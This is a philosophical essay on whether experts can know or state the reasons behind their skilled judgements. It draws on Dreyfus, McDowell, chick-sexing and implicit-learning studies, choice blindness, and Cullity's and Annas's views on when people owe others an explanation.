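Suppose a film director wants unfinished-sounding music for a scene that breaks off when a telephone rings. The pianist plays three continuations. In the first, the bass reaches the home note. The second is just as well made, but the bass stops just short of that note. In the third, the bass reaches the home note, but the continuation is clumsy, and the man likes it no better than the second.

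If his sensitivity to the bass is inferentially isolated, it gives him only a sense of which continuations are better. He can work out that the director does not want his usual favourite, but he likes the other two equally. He has to guess, and will often give the director the clumsy one.

If the information is available to his reasoning, he will choose the continuation that stops short. If the pianist then tells him that the telephone will ring on exactly the home note, he might object that the music will now sound finished, and ask for something else. He would be combining what he hears in the music with something he has just been told, though he still could not say what the bass is doing. On Waights Hickman's account, this would be good evidence that he has implicit knowledge.

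He might, however, know only that the music sounds unfinished, not why. The pianist could check by asking him to change one note so that the piece sounds finished. If he goes straight to the last bass note, he probably knows where the problem is, but if he tries notes at random until the music sounds right, he probably knows only that it sounded unfinished.

He could fail these tests and still be a good judge of music. His choices could be reasons-responsive, and Collins would still say he knows how to choose. But it would be harder to claim that *he* chooses the continuation because of the bass, rather than that something in him detects the bass and produces his verdict.

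If he passes, he also meets the condition from the argument from the Practicality Thesis that people can act for a reason only if they recognise the fact that provides it. He recognises the fact but cannot state it. So even if every reason must be knowable, it does not follow that everyone who knows a reason can report it.

### Dreyfus and McDowell on absorbed skill

Hubert Dreyfus thought that describing experts in terms of knowledge and reasoning gives the wrong picture of them. In his view, experts have learned to distinguish thousands of situations and simply see what to do in each. Beginners need rules, but he thought it wrong to assume that experts still follow them unconsciously. In a 2005 lecture he compared this assumption to thinking that a child's training wheels, once removed, are still on the bicycle but invisible. His example of expertise was a grandmaster playing very fast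 chess, though Barbara Montero argues that even these players deliberate consciously.

Dreyfus also used the case of Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who began to make wild throws to first base. Knoblauch could still make difficult plays when he had no time to think, but he had trouble with easy ones, which gave him time to think about his throw. Dreyfus concluded that concepts and reasons belong to a detached way of thinking, which is absent when skilled action goes well and spoils the action when it occurs.

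John McDowell replied that reason need not be detached. Someone who catches a frisbee on the spur of the moment does not think about how to move their arm, but they still understand what they are doing and, if asked, could say "catching this". McDowell thought that Knoblauch's trouble shows only that detached thinking can interfere with a skill, not that Knoblauch was acting without concepts when he threw well.

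Dreyfus's strongest point is that no general rule seems to cover what experts should do in situations they have never met before. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) give an answer close to McDowell's view. They define a skill as a disposition to gain the knowledge needed to act. Good conversationalists know at one moment that they should speak *now*, and a minute later that they should stop, without working from a formula about when to speak. Knowledge of this kind can be new in every situation, and people may be unable to express it without words like "now" and "this".

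This shows that Dreyfus was wrong to treat following general rules as the only alternative to acting without concepts, but it does not prove that concepts are at work in every skilled action. Dreyfus could say that people start to use concepts only when a question interrupts them, and that their answers describe what they were doing without revealing what guided them. McDowell could reply that people usually answer at once, without having to watch themselves or work anything out, which would be surprising if they had not understood what they were doing all along. This supports McDowell's view more strongly for the action as a whole than for its details, because the person in the park can say at once that they are catching a frisbee, but not why their hand went to the left.

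The composer-picker can also say that he is choosing the better continuation. If the pianist asks why he chose it, he might be able to say only that it sounds right *like that*. McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that a phrase like "that shade" can express a concept even if the speaker has no name for the colour, as long as they can recognise the shade again, at least for a short time. To test for such a concept, the pianist could play the man some new pieces and ask which of them sound right in the same way. If he picks out the ones in which the bass finally reaches the home note, and leaves out those that sound right for other reasons, he has a concept of what he hears but no name for it. If he can say only that each piece sounds right, Dreyfus's description fits him better.

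## Do experts really not know what guides them?

The composer-picker is imaginary, so we can stipulate that he says nothing about the bass. When researchers ask real experts what guides them, some say nothing, some leave most of it out, and some give a false explanation. Writers on expertise often treat all three as evidence that experts do not know what guides them. But an expert may say nothing because nobody has drawn their attention to the right feature, or leave things out because the question was bad.

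Most of the studies measure whether people can report what guided a choice soon after making it. The knowability thesis, however, concerns whether the agent *could come to know* the fact that counts in favour of the choice, and someone who fails the experimenter's test could still learn that fact later.

### Experts who say nothing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, because the males eat feed and will never lay. Philosophers, including Brandom, are interested in the people who do this job because they seem to know something they cannot justify. According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing*, expert sexers report that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

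Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers look for. Biederman had puzzled over 18 photographs of chicks' rear ends, on and off, for almost twenty years. The researchers asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important part of each photograph. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. When the researchers compared the bumps, they saw that the male ones were round and the female ones pointed or flat, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

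They then asked 36 people with no experience to sort the photographs by sex. Half of them next read a sheet that told them where to look and compared the male bump to a ball or a watermelon. Reading it took about a minute, and their score rose from about 60% to 84%. Those who tried again without the sheet did slightly worse than before. Five professionals, each with at least 18 years' experience, averaged only 72%. The novices who had read the sheet also tended to get the same photographs wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each photograph was 0.21 before the reading and 0.82 afterwards.

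The sheet did not turn anyone into a chick sexer. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle live birds, so they can squeeze the bumps to see their shape better. They reported sexing about 960 birds an hour at work and getting 99.4% right. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than about 97.2% of the time to earn anything. Someone who was right about 84% of live birds would have lost nearly five dollars on every hundred. The professionals said that they had reached 95% within a few months but needed years to learn the rare types, which the sheet hardly covers.

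The sexers could also say more about what guided them than philosophers tend to suggest. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which covers most of what is on the sheet. But none remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training, and they learned mainly by sexing live birds while experts checked the results. So even if a skilled person cannot state what guides them, someone else may be able to state much of it, which is all the observer reading of communicability requires.

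Horsey thinks the same is true of many skills that seem to consist in recognising a whole at a glance. Fluent readers, for example, feel that they take in whole words. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes, so they must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. Bird-watchers call a bird's overall look its "jizz", and say they can recognise it without being able to list the features that make it up. A crowd once gathered to see a distant wader whose jizz nobody recognised, and it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The tail was evidently part of what they usually recognised. Letters and tails are easy to separate from the whole, though, and it is less certain that everything an expert responds to can be separated as easily.

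An expert's silence is therefore weak evidence against the knowability thesis. A counterexample would have to be an expert who could not learn what they were responding to even with the help of other people's investigations, and silence doesn't show that. The roundness of the bump is a reason to put a chick in the tray for males, and Carlson accepted this as soon as someone drew it for him.

### Experts who say too little

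In an experiment that Arthur Reber published in 1967, people memorised strings of letters produced by an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. Reber did not tell them that there were rules until they had finished memorising. He then asked them which of some new strings obeyed the rules. They were right nearly four times out of five, although they could not say what the rules were. Reber called this implicit learning. The enthusiasts for serialism who recognised transposed replies are a weaker example from music.

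Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the participants may never have learned the grammar. Someone who has noticed only that many of the strings begin with the same two letters, or who just accepts any new string that looks like an old one, will often be right. Their failure to state the grammar doesn't show that they are unaware of what guides them, because the grammar did not guide them. Newell and Shanks conclude that a fair test must ask about the information people used. It must also be sensitive, giving people the same cues when they report as when they perform, and it should come as soon after the performance as possible.

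Letting people point is one way to meet these conditions. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked participants in a grammar experiment to underline the part of each letter string that made it right or wrong. The underlined parts accounted well for their judgements, so the participants apparently did know what they were responding to. But underlining is much like the composer-picker saying "that one", and it would not tell a listener why those letters belong together.

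Other researchers defend the idea of implicit learning against Newell and Shanks. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the evidence for it is only as good as the test of what people can report, but think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

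Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used a more lifelike task. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory, choosing how many workers to employ on each turn and trying to keep output at 9,000 tons. If *P* is the output in thousands of tons and *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, the factory follows the rule

new *P* = 2*W* − old *P*

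except that output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons, and on about two turns in three the computer moves it up or down by 1,000. Employing 600 workers produces 9,000 tons if the last output was 3,000, but only 6,000 tons if the last output was 6,000. The best workforce is always halfway between the last output and the target, which is simple to state but difficult to notice.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not how well they ran the factory. People who ran it well tended to answer slightly worse than people who ran it badly. Nine of the ten correlations Berry and Broadbent calculated between performance and answers were negative, although only one was statistically significant.

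Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offer a less mysterious explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. People who are good at the task keep the factory near its target, so they see less of how it behaves elsewhere than people who are bad at it, and the questions cover the whole range. In a test with 38 students, those who saw more combinations of output and workforce in the second half of the task hit the target less often but answered more questions correctly. The students got 56% of the questions right when they had seen the combination before and 39% when they had not.

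A second experiment, with 81 people, partly contradicted this explanation. People who had to aim for a new target in each round saw more of the factory, but they answered an average of 8.2 out of 24 questions correctly, compared with 9.7 for people whose target stayed the same. What people have seen probably explains some, but not all, of what they can say about the factory.

A study by Stanley and colleagues, described in Dienes and Fahey's *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, is harder to explain away. Learners stopped after every ten turns and gave full instructions for running the factory, and the experimenters measured how well other people did when they followed transcripts of these instructions. Learners often improved suddenly, but their instructions didn't help anyone until at least forty turns later. The test did detect useful instructions later on, so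 the delay was not simply due to a crude test. The learners seem to have acquired the skill before they could describe it. This fits the conclusion of *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (Marescaux, 1997) that people can become conscious of what they know about the factory.

Dienes and Fahey suspect that people learn to run the factory by storing responses that have worked before, without any general rule. After training 20 volunteers, they named each possible level of output and asked how many workers to employ. The volunteers were right for 26% of the levels they had met in training and only 7% of the others. Their success with a level did not seem to depend on whether they recognised it from training. If this is correct, they had no rule to state and could not reliably recall the cases that guided them. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that people can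 be guided by something they cannot report, although 20 people is a small sample for showing that success and recognition are unrelated.

Studies of working professionals give a similar picture. Newell and Shanks report that when 13 stockbrokers rated how much each of eight factors mattered to their decisions, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights that researchers calculated from the decisions themselves. But Harries and colleagues gave doctors a recognition test as well as asking for ratings. The doctors first decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor was shown twelve bar charts of how different doctors had weighed the evidence, and chose the three that seemed closest to their own approach. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

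Newell and Shanks take this as a sign that experts have more insight than the ratings suggest. They are right, but recognising a chart is much easier than drawing one, and about half the doctors failed even at that. Making a test more sensitive often means accepting a weaker response as a report. These results therefore suggest that experts have some access to what guides them, but do not show that they have report capacity.

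Athletes sometimes say very little about what they have just done. The American footballer Walter Payton said of his moves, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it." In an experiment that Bermúdez describes in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Beilock and colleagues asked golfers to list the steps in a typical putt, and later the steps in one they had just made. Experts gave longer lists than novices for the typical putt, but the shortest lists of all for their last putt. Psychologists call this expertise-induced amnesia.

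The philosopher Barbara Montero objects that the golfers were not real experts, because she reserves the word for people who have practised thoughtfully almost every day for about ten years. That leaves open what a professional would say. Fridland, in *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger*, explains that practice joins separate movements into chunks, so someone who once had to control six movements may need to control only two groups of three. A golfer who lists only two steps may therefore be accurately describing what she controlled, even if a coach with slow-motion film could list six.

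Whether incomplete reports count against the knowability thesis depends on *when* the agent has to be able to know their reasons, as in the case of the button whose benefit nobody can detect beforehand. The golfer can study the film the next day, and the sugar-factory manager can describe the method forty turns later. Both cases fit the thesis if it requires only that agents could come to know their reasons. A stricter thesis would require that they be able to know each reason at the moment they act on it, which looks doubtful for fast skills.

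### Experts who say something false

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence that people misexplain their own choices. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings on a table and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had judged by such things as quality, and when the experimenters asked whether position had influenced them, they did not believe it had.

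Newell and Shanks think the shoppers' explanation may be correct, although it looks like confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation of one's own choice that does not match what produced it. The shoppers mostly inspected the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it was no worse than the one before, they would end up with the last pair without considering where it was. In that case they did choose by quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, but not because they saw it on a Thursday.

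This is a good reply, but it does not make everything the shoppers said true. Any shopper who said the last pair was *better* was wrong about the stockings, and also misdescribed a rule that required only that the last pair be no worse. Nobody asked the shoppers how they had compared the pairs, so we don't know whether they could have described the rule.

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People pointed out only 13% of these swaps. Otherwise they usually explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

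Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs, and the computer swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials. The participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. The experimenters then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs, and they identified 84%. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention.

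Once people knew about the swaps, some may have worked out which pictures they would have preferred rather than remembered what happened. But 30 of the 41 had already brought up the changed pictures when asked only whether they had noticed anything special. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the task, nine said they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. If those eight knew this at the time, they were not sincere, so they were playing along rather than confabulating. Johansson's participants may have been fooled more often, since they saw only three swaps and a skilled conjuror's trick is harder to spot than a wrong picture on a screen. Still, the silence of Johansson's participants is much weaker evidence of blindness than it first seemed.

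Nisbett and Wilson had also claimed that people can explain their own choices hardly better than an outsider could. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in five studies with 1,144 people, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In some studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation for homes was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, whereas a group of decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. When people chose between films, it was 0.57.

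The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers did clearly worse than the participants, so the participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Participants knew less about how they had combined the features than about how they had weighted them. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified their whole method, though guessing would have given about 17%.

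This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally don't know what drives their choices. But the nine features appeared on the screen in words, and the researchers had told participants from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Someone who picked a home for its kitchen already had the word "kitchen", whereas a chick sexer looking at an unfamiliar bump, or the composer-picker listening to a bass line, has to find the feature before naming it.

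Experts, too, sometimes describe their skill wrongly. Cricket coaches tell batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and many good batters believe that they do. In a study Bermúdez describes, Land and McLeod recorded batters' eye movements and found that they watched the ball leave the bowler's hand, then looked ahead to where they expected it to bounce. A later study by Mann and colleagues found that elite batters turn their heads to follow the ball all the way, look ahead a second time to where the bat will meet it, and often do see the ball as they hit it. Bermúdez concludes that the advice largely matches what the best players do. That is rather generous, because the advice is about the eyes, not the head, but the later study does show that Land and McLeod's batters were less wrong than they seemed.

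People who explain themselves falsely are mistaken about their operative reasons, whereas the knowability thesis is about normative reasons. Being on the right-hand side of a table is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings, so the shoppers did not have a normative reason that they were unable to know. The ball's likely bounce did give the batters a good reason to look ahead, but they can come to know it. Anyone with an eye-tracker can show them where they looked, and they can then understand why looking there helps.

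False explanations cast more doubt on the assumption that people can find out their reasons by asking themselves. They may also keep people from finding out in other ways, since a batter who is sure that he watches the ball has little reason to check whether he does.

### When describing a skill spoils it

Describing a skill may also interfere with it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), Flegal and Anderson asked golfers to practise a putt and then spend five minutes either describing what they had done or working on an unrelated verbal task. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting then took about twice as many attempts to get back to their earlier standard as those who had done the other task. Describing it did not harm the less skilled golfers. But these golfers were not professionals, so Montero's objection applies here too. They also putted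 again immediately after describing their technique, so the result does not show that talking about a skill does lasting damage.

Thinking about technique may also explain some failures under pressure. In a 2001 study, Beilock and Carr taught beginners to putt. Some practised normally, some while listening for a particular word, and some in front of a camera after being told that golf professionals would study the film. When money later depended on the results, the first two groups got worse, but the filmed group improved. Beilock and Carr argue that pressure makes people attend to movements they normally make automatically, and that the camera had got the last group used to doing so.

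Bermúdez argues that skilled people can fail by paying too little attention to the action as well as by paying too much attention to their movements. He cites experiments by DeCaro and colleagues, who found that being watched harms performance on tasks people do by intuition, whereas high stakes harm performance on tasks that require them to hold information in mind. A baseball player like Knoblauch may fail at a simple throw because he is thinking about his arm, while another player may fail because he is thinking about the prize money instead of the throw. Bermúdez concludes that skilled people should attend to the action as a whole rather than to the movements that make it up.

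Bermúdez illustrates this with a football match in which his friend Lucho, who plays for the other team, has just scored. Bermúdez could chat with him, punch him, take the boot off his own sore foot or lie down on the warm grass. His habits equip him to do any of these things, so he has to keep his mind on the game to go on playing. Professional athletes also report coping with pressure by concentrating harder on what they are doing.

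This is a convincing reply to the claim that experts perform best with empty minds. But it only requires experts to attend to a goal. A player can concentrate on passing the ball without knowing why he put his foot where he did, and Bermúdez accepts that experts may not know such reasons.

The golfer's position differs from Nate's, although these experiments may make the two seem similar. Nate cannot learn about his surprise party without losing his reason to go in, because the party would no longer be a surprise. The slope of a green is still a reason for the golfer to aim to the left after she has described it. She may putt badly if she analyses her stroke just before playing it, but she can study it the day before.

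## When should an agent be expected to explain itself?

Someone who acts well for a reason they cannot state may still lack something, and others may be entitled to ask for an explanation. A passenger does not mind if the pilot cannot describe how she judges a landing, but a defendant wants to know why a judge has sent him to prison.

### The articulacy requirement

Julia Annas, who sides with Socrates in the *Gorgias*, holds that a true expert must be able to explain what they do and why. Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, sets out Annas's three conditions for a genuine skill: it can be taught, it has unifying principles that cover its whole field, and experts can use these principles to justify particular decisions. The second condition is strict enough to exclude a mechanic who can fix only Toyotas. In another of Plato's dialogues, Ion claims to know Homer but not much about other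 poets, and Socrates concludes that he has no expertise in poetry at all.

Annas is mainly interested in virtue, which she thinks has the structure of a skill. *Virtue as a skill* (1995) explains that philosophers who make this comparison expect virtuous people to reflect on what they do, extract the principles behind it, and justify it when necessary. Stonestreet's review of Annas's 2011 book, *Intelligent Virtue*, explains why. A learner who only copies a generous person will not know what to do in a situation the teacher never faced, so the learner has to understand the teacher's reasons. The explanation can come afterwards. A tennis player who did not stop to think during a rally, for example, can later explain why she came to the net.

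Stichter has two objections. The first is that Annas assumes, without argument, that some skills meet all three conditions. Her only example is medicine, and she takes Socrates' word that it does, although the Greeks themselves disagreed. *On Ancient Medicine* holds that doctors had learned what they knew by trial and error, without any deep theory.

The second objection is that many experts are inarticulate. Patricia Benner, who studied nurses, quotes a psychiatric nurse with more than 15 years' experience who tells doctors that a patient is psychotic and does not always know how to justify this, "But I am never wrong." Stichter suspects that the nurse is sometimes wrong, but the nurse's colleagues respect her judgement, and it would be odd to deny that she is an expert.

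Annas accepts that some people, such as gardeners, can be experts without being able to explain themselves, but she replies that virtue resembles only the skills that do require explanation. This deals with the counterexamples, but it makes the comparison with skill much less useful, because we would already have to know that virtue requires articulacy to know which skills to compare it with. The argument about learners is better, although it shows only that they must grasp the teacher's reasons. Learners may not have to state those reasons, because people can apply a rule to new cases without being able to put it into words. In an experiment Jean Berko published in 1958, most young children who saw a picture of an imaginary animal called a wug could say that two of them were "wugs", though few could have stated the rule for plurals.

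*Beyond intuitive know-how* (Tsai 2022) uses Ernest Sosa's example of a huntress to defend a larger role for reflection. A good huntress has to choose her shots as well as aim them. One evening, after a lot of wine, she sees a rabbit in the fog and shoots, though she thinks she will probably miss. She hits it because she aims well, but she misjudged her ability, so it is partly luck that she took a shot she could make. Her success would be a greater achievement if she had correctly judged that she could make the shot and had acted on that judgement.

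Tsai is right that experts need to know their limits, but the huntress can know that a shot is beyond her without being able to describe how she aims. Tsai also argues more directly for articulacy, claiming that people who can explain a skill succeed in a wider range of situations. That probably depends on the skill, since explaining the sugar factory to people did not make them better at running it.

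These writers have different kinds of explanation in mind. Annas wants a justification from general principles, while Tsai is more concerned with whether people can tell when their method will work and when it will fail. Stichter argues against Annas's version, and could accept that most experts can say *something* about what guides them. If the psychiatric nurse said that the patient kept glancing at an empty chair, she might be stating her operative reason correctly without citing a principle. *Knowing more than we can tell* (2017) takes a position between Annas and Dreyfus, holding that skilled people understand what they are doing through concepts but can put only some of this understanding into words.

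### Stupid goodness

In *Paradise Lost*, Satan comes to Eden to ruin Eve, but he is so struck by her innocence and beauty that for a moment he stops hating anyone. Milton calls him "stupidly good", meaning stunned. In *Stupid Goodness*, Cullity uses the phrase for an admirable response to reasons that the person cannot put into words. Satan deserves no credit for his response, because he did nothing to bring it about and soon talks himself out of it. But Cullity thinks we can still admire his brief goodness, just as we can admire a melodious voice without giving the singer credit for being born with it.

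On Cullity's account, people respond to a reason if they are sensitive to the fact that provides it, this sensitivity makes the situation seem to call for a certain response, and both of these guide what they do non-accidentally. They don't need to be able to put the reason into words. Someone may see that a particular joke will rescue an awkward dinner without knowing why. The painter J. M. W. Turner poured paint onto a sheet of paper and scratched and scrubbed at it until, by lunchtime, a ship had appeared in full detail. Each change helped to produce the effect he wanted, but when people asked him about one of his paintings of a storm at sea, he said only that he hoped never to be out in another storm.

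Cullity accepts that some philosophers will want to reserve the phrase "responding to a reason" for people who believe they have one. He does not mind giving up the phrase, because he is asking which responses are good, and responses that people cannot put into words are often good.

Cullity then divides morality into four parts. In one, inarticulacy is acceptable because all that matters is whether people respond to the right reasons. In another, people are encouraged to explain themselves. Suppose a neighbour has to block your drive in an emergency. She looks for an alternative, gives you as much notice as she can, apologises and offers to compensate you, but it never occurs to her to tell you why. Cullity thinks she has failed to treat you with respect, because you have the authority to ask for her reasons. If she had tried to explain but could not find the words, she would not have been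 disrespectful.

The third part of morality requires more than a correct statement. If you do not understand your neighbour's explanation, she may have to try again, perhaps with a story or an analogy. If you then understand the reason, it doesn't matter whether either of you can name it.

The fourth part discourages articulacy. People who keep quiet about their achievements in order to be modest are less modest than people who have no urge to boast. Stalin had a sentence added to his official biography saying that he never showed the slightest vanity. Cullity also finds something especially pure in people who rescued Jews from the Holocaust and could hardly say why. One of them, Margot, said that it was "pretty near impossible not to help". She could presumably have said that the people she helped were in danger, but helping them did not strike her as something that needed explaining.

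Rescuers like Margot may not be inarticulate. In *Virtue and Heroism* (Annas, 2015), other rescuers say that they did nothing unusual and that anyone would have done the same. Annas objects to theories on which we admire these people but must reject their own account of what they did. As a prediction, "anyone would have done the same" is false, since many of their neighbours did nothing. But the rescuers may have meant that the situation left no room for doubt about what to do, in which case they stated their reason quite well. Turner is a better example of someone who responds to reasons he cannot state.

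### Huckleberry Finn

Huck is a harder case because he has plenty to say about right and wrong, and most of it counts against what he does. In Twain's novel, he sets off to report Jim, who is hiding on their raft. Two armed men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether his companion is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "white". Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

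Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) treats Huck as a case of inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, usually for the worse, but Huck does so for the better. On Arpaly's reading, Huck cannot betray Jim because living with him has made Huck see him as a person like himself, although Huck never concludes that helping him is right. Cullity adds that Jim's situation *seems* to Huck to call for help even though he believes he ought not to give it, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Holton, as we saw, thinks Huck is simply confused.

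Even if Arpaly is right, Huck's goodness seems unreliable. With a little more willpower, he would have handed Jim over. Later, he goes along with Tom Sawyer's scheme to free Jim in the style of an adventure story, which keeps Jim locked in a hut for weeks when the boys could have got him out much sooner. When a woman asks whether anyone was hurt in a steamboat accident Huck has invented, he says no, although in his story a black man died. He may only be saying what he thinks she expects, but it is doubtful that he sees in other slaves what he sees in Jim.

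The objection does not show that Huck lied to the armed men for a bad reason, or for none. People who keep a promise today for a good reason may still break one tomorrow. Cullity and Markovits agree that a good motive can be admirable even if the person has it by luck, though Cullity denies that the person then deserves praise for it. Being more articulate probably would not make Huck more reliable either. His unreliability comes largely from a false belief about slavery, and if he had held that belief and been more articulate, he might have talked himself into reporting Jim, as Satan talks himself back into hatred.

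Being able to state the *right* reason would help Huck. If he could say that Jim is a person and that nobody may own a person, he would have an answer when his conscience troubled him for not giving Jim up. The same reason would apply equally to the man in the steamboat story.

### What a stated reason adds

At three in the morning, a nurse telephones the doctor on call about a patient whose pulse, temperature and blood pressure are all normal. She doesn't like the look of him, but she cannot say what is wrong. The doctor should probably get up and see him anyway. Now suppose a judge sentences a man to four years in prison, and his lawyer asks why she chose four years and not two. If she says that four felt right, nobody should accept her answer.

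If the nurse could state her reason, the doctor might be able to correct it. She might say that the patient looks greyer than yesterday, and the doctor might know that someone has changed the bulb above his bed. Without a reason to examine, the doctor can still look at her track record. Suppose the ward has records for 1,000 patient-nights, and the patient got seriously worse on 50 of them. The nurse raised the alarm on 60 nights and was right on 30. So a patient she worries about has one chance in two of getting seriously worse, compared with one in 47 for the others (20 out of 940). That is an excellent reason to come, although the doctor can't tell from it whether tonight's is a false alarm.

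The judge cannot have a track record of this kind. If the man commits another crime after his release, that may show someone's prediction was wrong, but not that the sentence was too short. Other judges might agree with her, but they might also share her prejudices. Stichter makes a similar point about chess. A master who says only "I saw that it was the right move" is still an expert as long as he keeps winning, but morality has no comparable measure of success, and people disagree about who the moral experts are.

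The nurse may not need to state her reasons to teach her skill. She can take a trainee round the ward and point out which patients worry her, as expert chick sexers do when they check a beginner's trays. Somebody else may even explain the skill better than she can, just as researchers wrote the sheet that taught novices to sort photographs of chicks. But teaching by example is slower, which matters when the learner has to act tomorrow. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral experts could not advise other people without knowing moral theory. That seems too strong, because a wise friend can often help by describing a similar case. But if a friend can say only "don't do it", you have nothing to use when the next problem comes up.

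Stated reasons are especially useful when a skill has to work in a new setting. If the nurse says that she looks for greyness in the face, a colleague can point out that this will be harder to see in patients with darker skin, and suggest checking their lips and gums as well. Her record on one ward would not have revealed the problem if nearly all her patients there were white. As Tsai points out, even Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accept that an expert's intuition works well only in normal conditions. The hospital could eventually find out from a new record whether her intuition works on the new ward, but patients might die in the meantime. General principles can also fail in new settings. Aristotle thought that doctors and navigators always have to consider the particular occasion, because no precept covers every case.

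People also state reasons to coordinate. The nurse cannot just tell the day shift to call the doctor if the patient looks unwell, because he may look fine to them when he would worry her. But a researcher could compare the times she raised the alarm with the patients' charts and work out a rule that the day shift could follow. Similarly, if a statistician found that the judge added a year for each previous conviction, lawyers could tell their clients what to expect without the judge having to explain anything.

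The man a judge has just sentenced is asking *her* to justify what she has done to him. The statistician's finding might tell him what guided her, but it would not be an adequate answer. If Cullity is right, part of treating him with respect is accepting that he is entitled to ask. Neither a good record nor anyone else's explanation can replace her answer here, although she might convey her reason by comparing his case with another.

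Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, explain why people expect more justification from a judge than from a nurse. They recommend asking who has to justify what, and to whom. In a small community, people may accept a decision because they know and trust the person who made it, as the doctor trusts the nurse. In a large modern society, most people affected by a public decision have never met whoever made it, so they need some other way to check that it was reasonable and impartial. That check does not require a complete moral theory. The US Supreme Court, for example, decides only cases that come before it and has to justify its decisions only to the citizens of one country.

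Whether an agent should be expected to explain a judgement depends on how people use it, as well as on who makes it. When Benner's psychiatric nurse tells a doctor that a patient is psychotic, the doctor can examine the patient and decide. But if a hospital relied on her judgement to hold the patient against their will, the patient would be entitled to hear the grounds, however often she had been right before.

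The judge might also give grounds that were not the real basis for her decision, since people are sometimes sincerely wrong about why they made a choice. Her statement would still be useful, because an appeal court can ask whether those grounds are good ones and the next defendant can insist that she apply them to him too. If she is harsher on black defendants, her stated grounds may hide this in any single case, and someone will have to compare many of her sentences to find it. So even when a track record cannot replace reasons, it can help show whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

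### When asking for reasons makes judgement worse

In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit (2022) warns against expecting people to make all their reasoning transparent. A Go grandmaster who had to play the moves he could best justify would play much worse. People under pressure to justify themselves may also invent arguments for conclusions they reached in some other way. They may then abandon a correct conclusion because someone refutes the invented argument.

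Kulveit gives the example of a conversation about whether to teach someone a productivity system. One speaker feels it would do the person no good but cannot say why. Pressed for a reason, the speaker mentions some research from a Twitter thread. The other replies that the studies are weak, and the first speaker gives in. But the speaker's misgivings came from meeting about a hundred people on courses, not from the studies. Kulveit thinks the speaker should have admitted to having no clear explanation, described this experience, and added that similar feelings had proved right more than half the time.

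That would be a better answer, but "more than half" means little by itself. If 60% of people give up such systems, and the speaker's misgivings are right 55% of the time, the misgivings are worthless. Someone who offers a track record instead of a reason should also say how often they would have been right without any skill.

The example of the grandmaster shows only that making people *choose* by what they can justify is a mistake. Annas would let him explain the game afterwards. But if he knows he will have to explain himself, he may be tempted to play moves that are easy to defend, just as a doctor who fears being sued may order a test the patient does not need.

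A commenter on Kulveit's post, ofer, gives the best reason for demanding an explanation anyway. People who make important decisions may be influenced by a wish for status or power without realising it, and having to justify themselves might improve their decisions. This argument is particularly strong where no track record is possible. A perceptive judge and a prejudiced one can both say that a four-year sentence felt right, and if we excuse the perceptive judge from giving reasons, we have to excuse the prejudiced one too. The prejudiced judge may well invent respectable grounds, as Kulveit would predict, but other people can then hold her to them.

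Cullity also thinks that people have some grounds for doubting themselves if they repeatedly fail to describe a reason that others deny exists. But he does not think they should give way whenever someone cleverer out-argues them.

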